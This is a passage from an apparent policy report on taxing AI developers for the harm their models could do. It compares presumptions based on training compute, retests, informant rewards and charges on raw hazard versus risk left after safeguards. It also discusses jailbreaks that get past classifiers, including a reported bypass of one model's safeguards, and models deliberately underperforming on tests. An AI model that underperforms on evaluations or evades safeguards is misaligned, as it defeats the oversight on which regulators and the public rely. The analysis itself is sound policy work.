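The other option is to charge in advance for the harm the regulator expects, which is closer to a capability levy. In the example, a charge of $150 million would stop the release. In the model, the best advance tax also leads to the right final decision on full release, but it doesn't reliably lead to the right size of trial. Developers with different beliefs respond to the same tax rate with trials of different sizes, and the regulator can only set a rate that suits them on average. A tax adjusted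 to each developer's beliefs would work, but the regulator would have to ask developers what they believe. They would then pretend to be more worried than they are, because a worried developer needs less discouragement and so gets a lower rate.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose staged testing instead. The regulator either approves the algorithm or limits it to a trial of a certain size, and decides on full release when the results are in. In the model, the ideal size of a trial is

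κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. Here N is the population, κ is the number of users at which a trial is certain to be informative, and α, which is below 1, controls how quickly the chance of learning something rises with the number of users. Λ compares the expected future benefit of the information with the cost of exposing one more person now. Suppose N is a million, κ is 10,000, α is 0.5 and the regulator puts Λ at 0.01. The best trial then has 2,500 users. An optimistic developer that puts Λ at 0.015 would want 5,625. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the regulator does, so a cap of 2,500 gives the right result for all of them, and the regulator never has to find out what they believe.

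This is a good argument against relying on a simple tax to control early releases, but a weaker one against a capability levy in general. The result concerns taxes charged at a constant rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax with a sudden jump, which confiscates the revenue of any developer that departs from the ideal plan, can do as well as staged testing. Such a tax is effectively a ban, but so is the top tier of a levy if the government sets it high enough. The proposal also assumes that a developer can withdraw a product after the trial, which is impossible for a model that people have already downloaded. If a release is irreversible, their economic model implies that the government should either allow it or forbid it.

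Staged testing doesn't solve the problem of understatement either. In the model, the trial produces a public result that both sides can trust, and developers differ only in what they honestly believe. A real developer might influence the result, and would have more reason to do so than under a levy, because after a bad result it would lose the whole market instead of paying a tax.

### Retests, back taxes and informants

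A retest after release is the most direct way to catch a developer that submitted an early version, because the assessor can compare the model it tested with the one customers use. Similar checks may have helped with cars. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reports the ICCT's view that the gap between official and real fuel use grew much less in the United States than in Europe because US authorities had long run independent tests of cars in use. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the two markets differ in other ways. The EU has since started to collect real-world data too, and the European Environment Agency's dataset for 2024 includes figures from 58 manufacturers.

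Retests of AI models would need the developer's cooperation, because the assessor has to switch off the safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Retests would also miss some cheating. If the agency retested half of all models each year and detected 40% of the understatement in those models, the chance of detection would be 0.2, which calls for a fine of four times the tax. A retest with the same weak methods would probably give the same low score, so the assessor would need people who are themselves good at elicitation.

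The agency would have more chances to discover an understatement if it could correct the bill later. Sweden's environmental agency can correct a plant's nitrogen oxides declaration for up to six years. If the chance of discovery were 20% each year, independent of other years, the total chance would be 49% after three years and 74% after six. The minimum fine would fall from four times the tax to about the same as the tax after three years, and to about a third of it after six. Developers would have to keep the exact version they submitted so that the agency could test it again. A company might also go bankrupt before the correction, so the agency could ask for a deposit from any developer whose model scored just below a boundary. A deposit would be milder than assuming the worst about every model until its developer showed otherwise.

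A developer that made an honest mistake should probably owe back taxes but no fine. Zinner reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had occurred. A developer in that position should owe the unpaid tax with interest. Adding a fine of several times the tax would give it a reason to stop looking for its own mistakes.

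Rewards for whistleblowers would help most with the cheating that tests can't detect. An outsider who sees one filed score can't know that the company left out two others, but the engineers who ran the tests do. The US Internal Revenue Service already pays informants between 15% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. If the agency collected a $200 million tax and an $800 million fine, the minimum reward at those rates would be $150 million, enough to tempt even a well-paid engineer with shares in the company. If rewards raised the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.5, the minimum fine needed to deter cheating would drop from four times the tax to the tax itself. Rewards that large would also attract many false accusations, which the agency would have to investigate.

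Informants are less useful against weak elicitation because there may be nothing to report. A manager who gives the testing team a small budget breaks no rule. The agency could make weak elicitation easier to police by requiring the developer to sign a statement of how it tested the model, how many runs it made and whether anyone inside had got better results. The checklist that METR gave OpenAI for GPT-5 could be a starting point. If the developer denied having better results, an engineer who knew of one could report the false statement.

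## Taxing by compute unless tests show otherwise

A government could tax each model by its training compute, which developers would struggle to dispute, then raise or lower the bill if tests show the model is more or less dangerous than its compute suggests. The compute-based bill would be a presumption, meaning a value the law assumes until someone proves otherwise. Sweden does something similar when it charges plants without approved monitors for an assumed rate of emissions.

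This approach is attractive because developers with safe models would have a reason to produce evidence of safety themselves. In theory, this could eventually reveal which models are dangerous too.

### How certification spreads

Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2022) worked out the theory for pollution in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*. For an AI example, suppose three developers, Dogwood, Elm and Fir, each train one model with 10²⁶ operations, so they would owe the same compute tax. Their models do $10 million, $70 million and $100 million of expected harm a year, respectively. The government knows only that the average is $60 million, so it charges each developer that amount. But any developer that can prove its own model's expected harm may pay that amount instead.

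Dogwood accepts at once, because proof cuts its bill to $10 million. Elm would pay more if it revealed that its model does $70 million of harm, so it stays silent, as does Fir. The government can then work out that the two silent developers' models do an average of $85 million of harm, and it raises each developer's bill to that amount. Elm would now pay less by certifying, so it does. Only Fir is left, and the government can infer that its model does $100 million of harm, although Fir has proved nothing.

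| Stage | Dogwood pays | Elm pays | Fir pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has certified | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Dogwood has certified | $10 million | $85 million | $85 million |
| Elm has certified too | $10 million | $70 million | $100 million |

The total is $180 million throughout, but by the end each developer pays for its own harm and would save money by reducing it.

The gains can be large when a few producers do most of the harm. Cicala and colleagues applied the idea to methane leaks from oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin, citing a survey in which 15% of sites caused 70% of emissions. They estimate that a tax on output would cut methane from the wells drilled in 2019 by about 4%, for a net gain of $60 million. A tax on each well's own emissions, which certification would approximate, would cut it by about half, for a net gain of $1.2 billion. Checking the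 3,000 wells with cameras would cost about $3 million.

When certifying is expensive, the sequence can stop early. If it cost $20 million, Dogwood would still certify, but Elm wouldn't, because it would save only $15 million. Elm and Fir would both still pay $85 million, which is $15 million too much for Elm and $15 million too little for Fir. In the model, some firms stay unrevealed unless certifying is free.

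Firms can also certify too much. If certifying cost $12 million, Elm would do it to save $15 million, but Fir's bill would rise by the same amount. The government would collect no more than before, and society would gain only if the corrected bills changed how Elm and Fir behaved. Cicala and colleagues therefore recommend a fee for certifying. The case for a fee is weaker in AI, because testing a model also helps its developer make it safer.

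Another problem is that producers may be able to sell where the tax doesn't apply. In a simulation of Brazilian steel exports to rich countries, a plain border tariff achieved 58.9% of the ideal policy's gain. Adding certification without a fee reduced that to 58.4%, while certification with the best fee raised it to 71.5%. Under such schemes, cleaner producers may export while dirtier ones sell at home, untaxed. An AI developer could likewise sell its certified models in a country with a levy and its more dangerous ones elsewhere. Misuse of the more dangerous models could still harm people in the first country.

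### Why the sequence could stall for AI

The model assumes that the government knows the average harm, but nobody knows it for AI, and a wrong guess can stop the sequence. If the government thought the three developers averaged $40 million, Dogwood would certify, and the government would then estimate the other two at $55 million each. Elm, whose harm is $70 million, would have no reason to certify.

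It also assumes that firms can make themselves look dirtier than they are, but not cleaner. AI developers can make their models look less dangerous than they are through weak elicitation. If Fir could cheaply obtain a test result that implied $70 million of harm, it would certify alongside Elm, and its certificate would understate its harm by $30 million. Gas producers may already benefit from certificates like this. Almost 40% of US gas has a third-party certificate, according to *Certified Gaslighting*, a report by Earthworks, which campaigns against the industry. The report also found that the monitors at well sites regularly missed pollution.

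Even an honest developer would struggle to certify, because a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. An assessor could respond by giving partial credit:

bill = presumed harm − w × (presumed harm − measured harm)

Here w is the weight of the evidence, from 0 for no evidence to 1 for proof. Suppose the law presumes $100 million of harm and the tests imply $20 million. With a weight of 0.25, perhaps for tests the developer ran itself, the bill would be $80 million. With a weight of 0.75, for tests by a strong outside team, it would be $40 million.

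Partial credit makes a false certificate less profitable, but it also makes the sequence more likely to stall. At a weight of 0.5, certifying would save Elm $7.5 million instead of $15 million, so Elm wouldn't certify if the test cost more than $7.5 million. The government could restart the sequence by presuming more harm than the average. According to Cicala and colleagues, the EU's carbon border charge was set to do this by charging uncertified producers for average emissions plus a markup. A markup would also overcharge developers whose models are safe but who can't show it, and in AI that could be most developers of safe models.

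### What could count as evidence

Poor results on general tests may be enough to show that a weak model is not dangerous. A model that fails ordinary science questions is unlikely to be much help with a biological weapon. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest a screen of this kind, in which a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, would need no further testing. Their cut-offs are only illustrative, and the screen measures general ability, not dangerous capability, but it is cheap to run. It would not spare frontier developers, which owe the most tax, from further testing.

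Those developers could offer facts about how they built the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the number of parameters, how the developer selected its data, and what tools it expects the model to use. An assessor can check these against records. If a developer left virology papers out of the training data, that would support a lower biology score, though not conclusively, because someone with the model's weights could train it on those papers later.

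The most persuasive evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities would probably come from an outside team that tried hard to elicit them and failed. A developer could give the team full access, including the right to fine-tune the model, and promise it several million dollars for a high score on dangerous tasks. The developer wants a low score, so the payment would give the team the opposite incentive. The team's failure would still be weak evidence that attackers with better tools would fail a year later, so a certificate based on the test should expire.

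### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act presumes capability from training compute, though no tax depends on it. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that has them counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk.

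The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may happen before training ends. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof, and the test is whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of risk into question. Its obligations continue while the Commission decides. A provider that wins must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and it can lose the exemption if it gave misleading information. A levy could copy most of this process, with the developer paying the presumed bill first and getting a refund if it won.

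The test for a successful challenge would suit a tax less well. A provider can succeed by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, a standard the Commission says will move as models improve. A model as dangerous as last year's most advanced could therefore escape the tax because newer models had surpassed it. The tax would have to depend on how much harm the model could do, regardless of how it compared with its competitors.

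The EU rule also sorts models into only two groups, so a levy that copied it would jump at 10²⁵ operations. A presumed bill that rose smoothly with compute would avoid this jump.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, did not change the threshold, which is still 10²⁵ in the official text as amended up to 27 July 2026. The Commission can change it or add benchmarks without a new Act. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, want regulators to review the threshold regularly. The think tank CERRE (2025) objects that such "unidimensional" thresholds depart from the approach in the rest of the Act, which was meant to be neutral between technologies.

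Enforcement has barely begun. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to models and to fine a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The first test of these powers, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, not over how models are classified. It is unclear whether any provider has overturned the presumption, so the Act is an example of how to write such a rule, but it is too early to tell how well one works.

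### A benchmark score for the AI Act

The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, has published six outside studies on how to classify models. In one of them, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose measuring high-impact capabilities directly. They apply principal component analysis to data on more than 30 models to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between the models.

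The largest weight, 3.27, goes to GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions. MMLU-Pro gets 2.60, the mathematics test MATH-level-5 gets 2.30 and the programming test HumanEval gets 1.98. Subtracting 5.25 from the weighted sum gives the score, so a model with 50%, 70%, 60% and 90% on these four tests would score about 1.37. That is above GPT-4o's score of 0.99, which Hobbhahn and colleagues use as an example of where the line could be.

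GPT-4o was released in 2024, and every leading model is now far more capable. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025, and they recommend replacing saturated benchmarks and updating the thresholds every six months.

The proposal would remove one cause of stalling, because it suggests that a benchmark should take no more than about $1,000 and three days of one person's work. With so little required, almost any tax saving would justify a test. To address developers that underperform on purpose, the proposal would use the regulator's results if they are much better than the developer's and were obtained with the methods the developer says it used. According to the proposal, fixed instructions leave little room for weak elicitation on question-and-answer tests, but more on tests of AI agents.

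But the score measures general ability, which is what matters under the Act, rather than danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that programming benchmarks would not help to assess biological capabilities. For a levy, their score would be more useful for improving the presumption than for overturning it. A tax bill based on both compute and general ability would initially reflect a model's danger more accurately than one based on compute alone, and developers could then use tests of dangerous tasks to dispute any remaining error.

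### Two presumptive taxes on AI

Vincent's tax on value drawn from public data starts from a presumed share, with 50% as a placeholder. The rate would rise as models became more capable. A company could avoid the tax by explaining where the capability came from. It would list its data, show how it acquired each part and how much it used, and run ablations, which train a model without some of the data to see which abilities it loses. Auditors would use this evidence to set a lower rate.

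Vincent asks companies to prove that something exists, such as a licence or a link between licensed data and an ability, which is easier than proving that a model can't do something. A capability levy could use the same ablations. If small versions of a model were much worse at virology when trained without certain papers, a developer that left those papers out of the full model would have a better case for a lower bill. Vincent concedes that attributing abilities to data will always be imperfect, and that the scheme fails if companies capture the auditors.

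Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax with a presumption against companies that under-report. Cloud providers would first try to verify how many tokens a model had processed. If they couldn't, the company would pay a norm rate based on average use for that type of model. Auditors would demand access to the model's inner workings only as a last resort. The idea of a norm rate comes from Norway, which taxes oil companies on a price set by a public board so that a company can't cut its tax by claiming to have sold oil cheaply to an affiliate. Irwin and colleagues call norm rates for AI an unsolved problem.

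A capability levy could use a norm score predicted from a model's other results. If a model's programming results predicted 75 on the hacking test and its developer reported 50, the developer would pay as if the score were 75 unless it could explain the gap. The agency wouldn't have to prove cheating, which is the main difficulty with fines. But some models are worse at hacking than at ordinary programming, and their developers would have to prove this or pay the higher levy.

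### Who gains from silence

Setting the norm at the average benefits companies that are above it. Suppose the norm is 1,000 tokens per request and a company's model uses 3,000. If the company reports 200, the most it can be billed for at the norm stage is 1,000. Vincent's presumption has the same weakness, because a company that gets 80% of its earnings from common data has no reason to challenge a presumption of 50%. The sliding rate in Cicala and colleagues' design reduces this advantage as safer firms are no longer counted in the average.

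| Scheme | What the law presumes | Who must prove otherwise | Who gains from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicala and colleagues' certification | The average harm of uncertified firms | The firm | Firms worse than that average |
| AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations | High-impact capabilities | The provider | Nobody, if the Commission can count the compute |
| AI Act, below 10²⁵ operations | Nothing | The Commission | Providers of dangerous models that took little compute |
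| Vincent's data tax | A fixed share of earnings from common data | The company | Companies that depend on common data more than that |
| Irwin and colleagues' norm rate | Average token use | The company | Companies that use more than the average |

Evidence should therefore be able to raise a developer's bill as well as lower it. The simplest rule is that the developer must prove whatever would lower the bill, and the assessor must prove whatever would raise it. This suits dangerous-capability tests, because passing a test is much stronger evidence that a model has a capability than failing is that it lacks one.

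Taxing by compute unless tests show otherwise also suits agencies with few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. A unit that small could check developers' evidence and investigate a few suspicious models, but it could hardly gather all the evidence needed to show that each model on the market is dangerous.

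### Dangerous models trained with little compute

A presumption based on compute works worst for models that took little compute to make, such as copies distilled from a stronger model, models fine-tuned for harm, and specialised biology models. Their presumed tax would be close to zero, so their developers would have no reason to volunteer evidence.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if it decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data among these criteria. Another Joint Research Centre study proposes counting a model's users, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A provider must wait six months before asking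 the Commission to reconsider a designation, and must give new reasons.

But the Commission has to find the model first. Under the guidelines, until it adopts benchmarks, only crossing the compute threshold and certain modifications of models already above it trigger the duty to notify. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning has typically taken about 1% of that, so a dangerous version could stay far below the limit. Designation also covers only general-purpose models, so a model that could design pathogens but do little else would probably fall outside these rules, however dangerous it was.

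A levy could close some of these gaps by making test results a second trigger. Any developer whose model passed a cheap test of biology or hacking skills would have to report it, regardless of how much compute it used or how narrow it was. The test would have to measure those skills directly, since a specialised model might fail a general knowledge test.

The date the charge starts also matters. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model the Commission designates under the Annex XIII criteria takes on the extra obligations only once the Commission informs it. If a levy worked that way and the agency took 18 months to find a model that should owe $200 million a year, the developer would save $300 million by not reporting the result. Charging from the date of release would recover that money, but only from developers the agency caught, so the law would still need a fine for hiding a known result.

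These measures would collect little from an anonymous group that posted a dangerous model online, or from a small company with few assets. In those cases, a levy on the developer of the original model might do more good, if it were based on how dangerous others could cheaply make that model.

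## Taxing the raw hazard or the risk left after safeguards

A tax based on how dangerous others could make a model would ignore its developer's safeguards. That suits a model anyone can download and modify. But many models run only on their developers' servers, where separate systems block dangerous requests. Taxing such a model on what it could do without those systems might mean taxing dangerous capabilities that very few people can use.

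### Hazard, exposure and safeguards

The harm to expect from a model in a year is roughly

expected harm = hazard × exposure × (1 − s)

Hazard here is the average harm an attempt at misuse would do if nothing blocked it, exposure is the number of attempts in a year, and s is the share of misuse that safeguards stop. Suppose the average attempt would do $1 million of harm (most would do none and a few would do a great deal) and people make 1,000 attempts a year. Without safeguards, the model would do $1 billion of harm a year. With safeguards that stop 99% of misuse (s = 0.99), it would do $10 million.

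A charge on the raw hazard leaves out s, so the developer owes the same however good its safeguards are. Raising s from 99% to 99.5% would prevent $5 million of harm a year. If that cost $2 million, it would be well worth doing, but it wouldn't reduce the developer's tax. Under a charge on residual risk, it would cut the tax by $5 million.

If the tax is based on residual risk, a small error in s changes the bill by a larger percentage when the safeguards are better. If the assessor's estimate drops from 99% to 98%, the bill doubles from $10 million to $20 million. A drop from 50% to 49% also adds $10 million, but to a bill of $500 million.

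More testing helps with part of this, because attempts to get past safeguards are easy to automate. If about 100 of 10,000 attempts succeeded, chance alone would typically change the tax bill by only about 10%. But those attempts would use methods the testers already know. Attackers look for new ones and share them, so a single bypass posted online could turn thousands of failures into successes.

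### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, separate AI systems called classifiers watch for misuse of Fable 5. They pass suspected distillation attempts and requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

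A test of raw hazard would give all three versions the same score. An assessment of residual risk needs separate values for exposure and s for each version and kind of danger. If vetted customers made only five attempts at misuse a year with Mythos 5 and nothing stopped them, the expected harm in the running example would be $5 million, half of Fable 5's $10 million. Choosing customers carefully can therefore reduce expected harm as much as blocking requests can.

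When Fable 5's classifiers catch misuse, the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. If help from Opus 4.8 did 5% as much harm as help from Fable 5, then 1,000 attempts, with 990 of them diverted, would do about $60 million of harm, compared with $10 million if those 990 were blocked outright. But those attackers could have used Opus 4.8 anyway. The extra $50 million should count toward the tax on Opus 4.8, and charging Fable 5 for it as well would count the same harm twice.

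Anthropic had several reasons to think that s was high. Outsiders in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a bypass that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and found none. An outside partner got no help with single harmful requests about cyberattacks, even with 30 publicly known bypass techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely.

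None of these results gives a value for s. If people find universal jailbreaks at random, finding none in 1,000 hours is still consistent with a rate of about one every 330 hours, and the public would spend far more than 1,000 hours trying.

### A dispute three days after launch

On June 12 the US government put export controls on both models. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, but it could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

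Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. The company concluded that the bypass had not unlocked any capability unique to Fable 5. It trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests, and it restored access on July 1. By Anthropic's account, the government's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

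The 99% figure describes one technique, so it isn't the value of s for the whole model. The episode shows why people would argue about how to define s. If s is the share of harmful requests that safeguards stop, the Amazon bypass was a failure and the tax should rise. If s is the share of harm they prevent, the bypass hardly matters, since weaker models would have given the same help. The second definition is right for a corrective tax, but someone then has to judge how much harm each bypass lets through, and Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to do that.

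Anthropic is drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others can get it. The first two criteria resemble hazard in the formula, and the other two affect exposure. An assessor could use such scores to decide which jailbreaks should raise a developer's tax, but it would have to do the scoring itself, because the companies writing the scale would also be paying the tax.

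Safeguards also change within a tax year. Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks and came back with a stricter classifier. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released an upgrade, Fable 5.1, in September and adjusted the safeguards again. The assessor would need to average the safeguards' effectiveness over the year. If s were 98% for three months and 99.5% for nine, an average of 0.875% of misuse would get through, and the bill in the running example would be $8.75 million.

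### The case for taxing the hazard

Classifiers on a developer's servers can't stop someone who has stolen the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. In the running example, a 2% yearly chance of a theft that leads to $1 billion of misuse adds $20 million to the $10 million of expected harm that gets past the classifiers. An assessor who looked only at the classifiers would therefore miss two-thirds of the risk.

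For a model with public weights, the raw hazard and the residual risk are nearly the same, because users can remove its safeguards. The developer also cannot take the weights back once they are published. In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the need for stronger safeguards on irreversible releases.

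Safeguards can also fail after the government has fixed the bill. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a universal jailbreak becomes widely known, and that half of all misuse then gets through until the developer repairs the safeguards. If the repair takes a month, the average share of misuse getting through rises from 1% to about 1.4%. If it takes six months, the share rises to about 3.5%, and the right bill is about three and a half times as high. A test at the start of the year doesn't measure how likely such a failure is or how quickly the developer would respond.

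Assessments of safeguards can also easily be too optimistic. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient, then released a model publicly less than three months later. The company may well have been right both times, since it had improved its safeguards in between. But under a tax on residual risk, that change of mind would have saved the company a great deal of money, and much of the evidence for it came from the company itself. Hazard scores are noisy too, but an assessor can produce them without predicting how well safeguards will withstand attacks nobody has tried yet.

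### The case for taxing what is left

Harm still depends on residual risk, which a charge on hazard can greatly overstate or understate. To collect a reasonable amount, the government would probably set the rate to match average safeguards. If the average developer stops 95% of misuse, each developer would pay for the other 5%, or $50 million in the running example. A developer that stops 99% would pay five times the harm its model causes, and one that stops 90% would pay half.

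Even without a tax, developers have some reason to build safeguards. Anthropic had said it would release a model like Fable 5 widely only with safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

But safeguards also annoy paying customers. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless, and it wants to narrow them as soon as it can. Suppose looser classifiers would bring a developer $6 million a year in extra profit but lower s from 99% to 98%, which adds $10 million of harm. A developer that pays tax on the hazard would loosen them, while one that pays tax on residual risk would loosen them only if the extra profit were more than $10 million, which is roughly the point where the benefit outweighs the harm.

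### How wide the estimates are

Quantitative models of AI misuse break the harm into factors, much as the formula does, and estimate each one. SaferAI, a French non-profit, did this in 2025 for nine kinds of cyberattack. It asked human experts, and language models standing in for experts, how a model's benchmark scores would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

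Multiplying uncertain factors gives a very uncertain answer. Suppose there are five factors, and the plausible range for each runs from a third of the best estimate to three times it. If the errors are independent, the range for the product runs from about a twelfth of the central estimate to twelve times it, because 3 to the power of √5 is about 12. For a central estimate of $10 million, the plausible range would be from less than $1 million to almost $120 million.

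Wider ranges raise the tax even if everyone agrees on the central estimate, because a corrective tax should charge the average harm over all the possibilities, and the worst possibilities pull the average up. If the ranges are 90% intervals and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average harm in this example is about $30 million. If each factor's range instead ran from a fifth of its best estimate to five times that estimate, the average would be about $110 million. Two careful assessors with the same best guess could send bills that differ almost fourfold because one of them was less sure. This would at least give a developer with good safeguards a reason to share its evidence.

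Companies in aviation and nuclear power support their risk estimates with safety cases, which are structured arguments based on evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, presents them as a goal. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

### A legal limit on estimated risk

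The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would regulate by estimated risk despite these difficulties. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) offers four ways for the government to slow AI development, including a temporary pause. Another would make companies devote minimum shares of their computing power to serving outside customers (perhaps 70%) and to safety work that they publish (perhaps 25%). A third would bar companies from automating AI research with any model that finished training in, say, the past nine months.

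Lifland and colleagues regard all of these as imperfect proxies for risk. They prefer to set a maximum level of risk and have outside assessors judge whether each company stays below it. The limit could be, for example, a 1% existential risk per month, or about 11% over a year.

Like a levy on residual risk, this option would let companies reduce their risk in whatever way was cheapest. They might agree to use safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, or move faster when they had strong evidence of safety. But Lifland and colleagues warn that risk assessment is subjective, so this option is less robust than the others to a malicious or incompetent government. It would also take longer to prepare.

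Honest disagreement between assessors would matter less under a levy than under a fixed limit. If one assessor put a company's risk at 0.5% a month and another at 1.5%, the choice of assessor would decide whether the company broke a 1% limit. Under a levy, the higher estimate would triple the company's bill. A levy would also give a company already below the limit a reason to reduce its risk further. But it would offer little more protection against abuse than a limit, because an official who wanted to punish a company could pick an estimate from the high end of a very wide range.

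### Hazard levels with matching safeguards

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, starts from the hazard instead. It criticizes the current system, in which companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Its plan, which includes no tax, would have federal agencies and national laboratories publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with the safeguards required at each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners working inside the companies would test whether each model's safeguards matched its risk and protected it from theft and misuse.

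Such a scale works only if it assigns levels without counting safeguards. Otherwise, good safeguards could move a model down a level, and the developer could then remove them because the lower level didn't require them.

The paper uses the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities as one of its models, and these avoid the problem. The department's standard, DOE-STD-1027, categorizes facilities by the harm an unmitigated release could cause. The analysis considers the amount and form of the radioactive material and the energy that could disperse it, but not the ventilation or fire-suppression systems that might contain it. However, the standard lets a facility exclude some material in containers that have passed strict tests.

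A levy on hazard could make a similar exception for protection that stays with the model if someone steals it. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data might qualify, but classifiers that run on the developer's servers would not.

Mandatory safeguards would also soften the main objection to a tax on hazard, which is that it would not reward developers for protecting their models. The law would require a minimum level of protection, but few developers would have a reason to exceed it, so the government would have to keep raising the minimum as attacks improved.

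### Charging for both

A levy could also combine the two bases. Let f be the chance that safeguards stop mattering altogether during the year, for example because someone steals the weights. The bill would then be

hazard × exposure × (f + (1 − f) × (1 − s))

If the developer publishes the weights, f is 1 and the tax is charged on the raw hazard. If f were 0, the tax would be charged only on the misuse that gets past the safeguards. With f at 2%, a drop in s from 99% to 98% raises the bill by a third, from about $30 million to $40 million, whereas the bill would double if f were 0. Improving s still saves the developer 98% of what it would save if f were 0. The developer could also lower f by protecting the weights better, and an inspector could check that protection.

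A cruder compromise is to tax the raw hazard but give developers a credit for verified safeguards, capped for example at 95% of the tax. The table compares these designs for the model in the running example.

| Share of misuse stopped | Residual risk only | Hazard, at a 5% rate | Hazard, with credit capped at 95% | Combined charge, f = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 million | $50 million | $100 million | $118 million |
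| 98% | $20 million | $50 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| 99% | $10 million | $50 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| 99.9% | $1 million | $50 million | $50 million | $21 million |

The cap would end arguments over whether safeguards stop 98% or 99% of misuse, but it would remove the tax incentive to improve them beyond 95%. In the example, improving them from 98% to 99.9% would prevent $19 million of harm a year. The combined charge keeps that incentive, so it is probably the better design. Its weak point is that f is hard to estimate, because there is little data on how often frontier models are stolen. Setting f at 4% instead of 2% would add about $20 million to the bill.

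Under either design, the discount should last only as long as the safeguards work. The assessor could grant it month by month and suspend it from the day a serious bypass became known until the developer fixed the bypass. This would give developers a financial reason to fix bypasses quickly.

Eyal and Arbel would also combine credits with penalties. Companies could claim an AI Safety Research Tax Credit, and customers who bought certified products could claim an AI Reliability Credit, modelled on tax breaks for energy efficiency. Companies whose AI endangered the public would pay graduated surcharges and might have to return past tax benefits. The penalties would fund public research on safety.

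A credit for research spending is easier to administer than a discount for good safeguards, because the Internal Revenue Service already evaluates claims for research credits. But the credit would pay as much for a classifier that fails as for one that works. Companies could also present ordinary research as safety research. Eyal and Arbel call this "safety-washing" and propose requiring detailed documentation to address it.

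Research credits make most sense for work that other developers can use, because a company taxed only on its own risk gets no reward from the levy for making its competitors' models safer. If a safeguard protects only the company's own model, the company already pays a lower levy, so a credit would reward the same improvement twice.

The credit for customers would draw some people away from less safe products, but it would also encourage more use overall, which could partly defeat its purpose. If use of a certified model and attempts to misuse it both doubled, the expected harm from that model would double even though its safeguards were as good as before.

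## Abilities that serve both attack and defence, and the incentive to remove them

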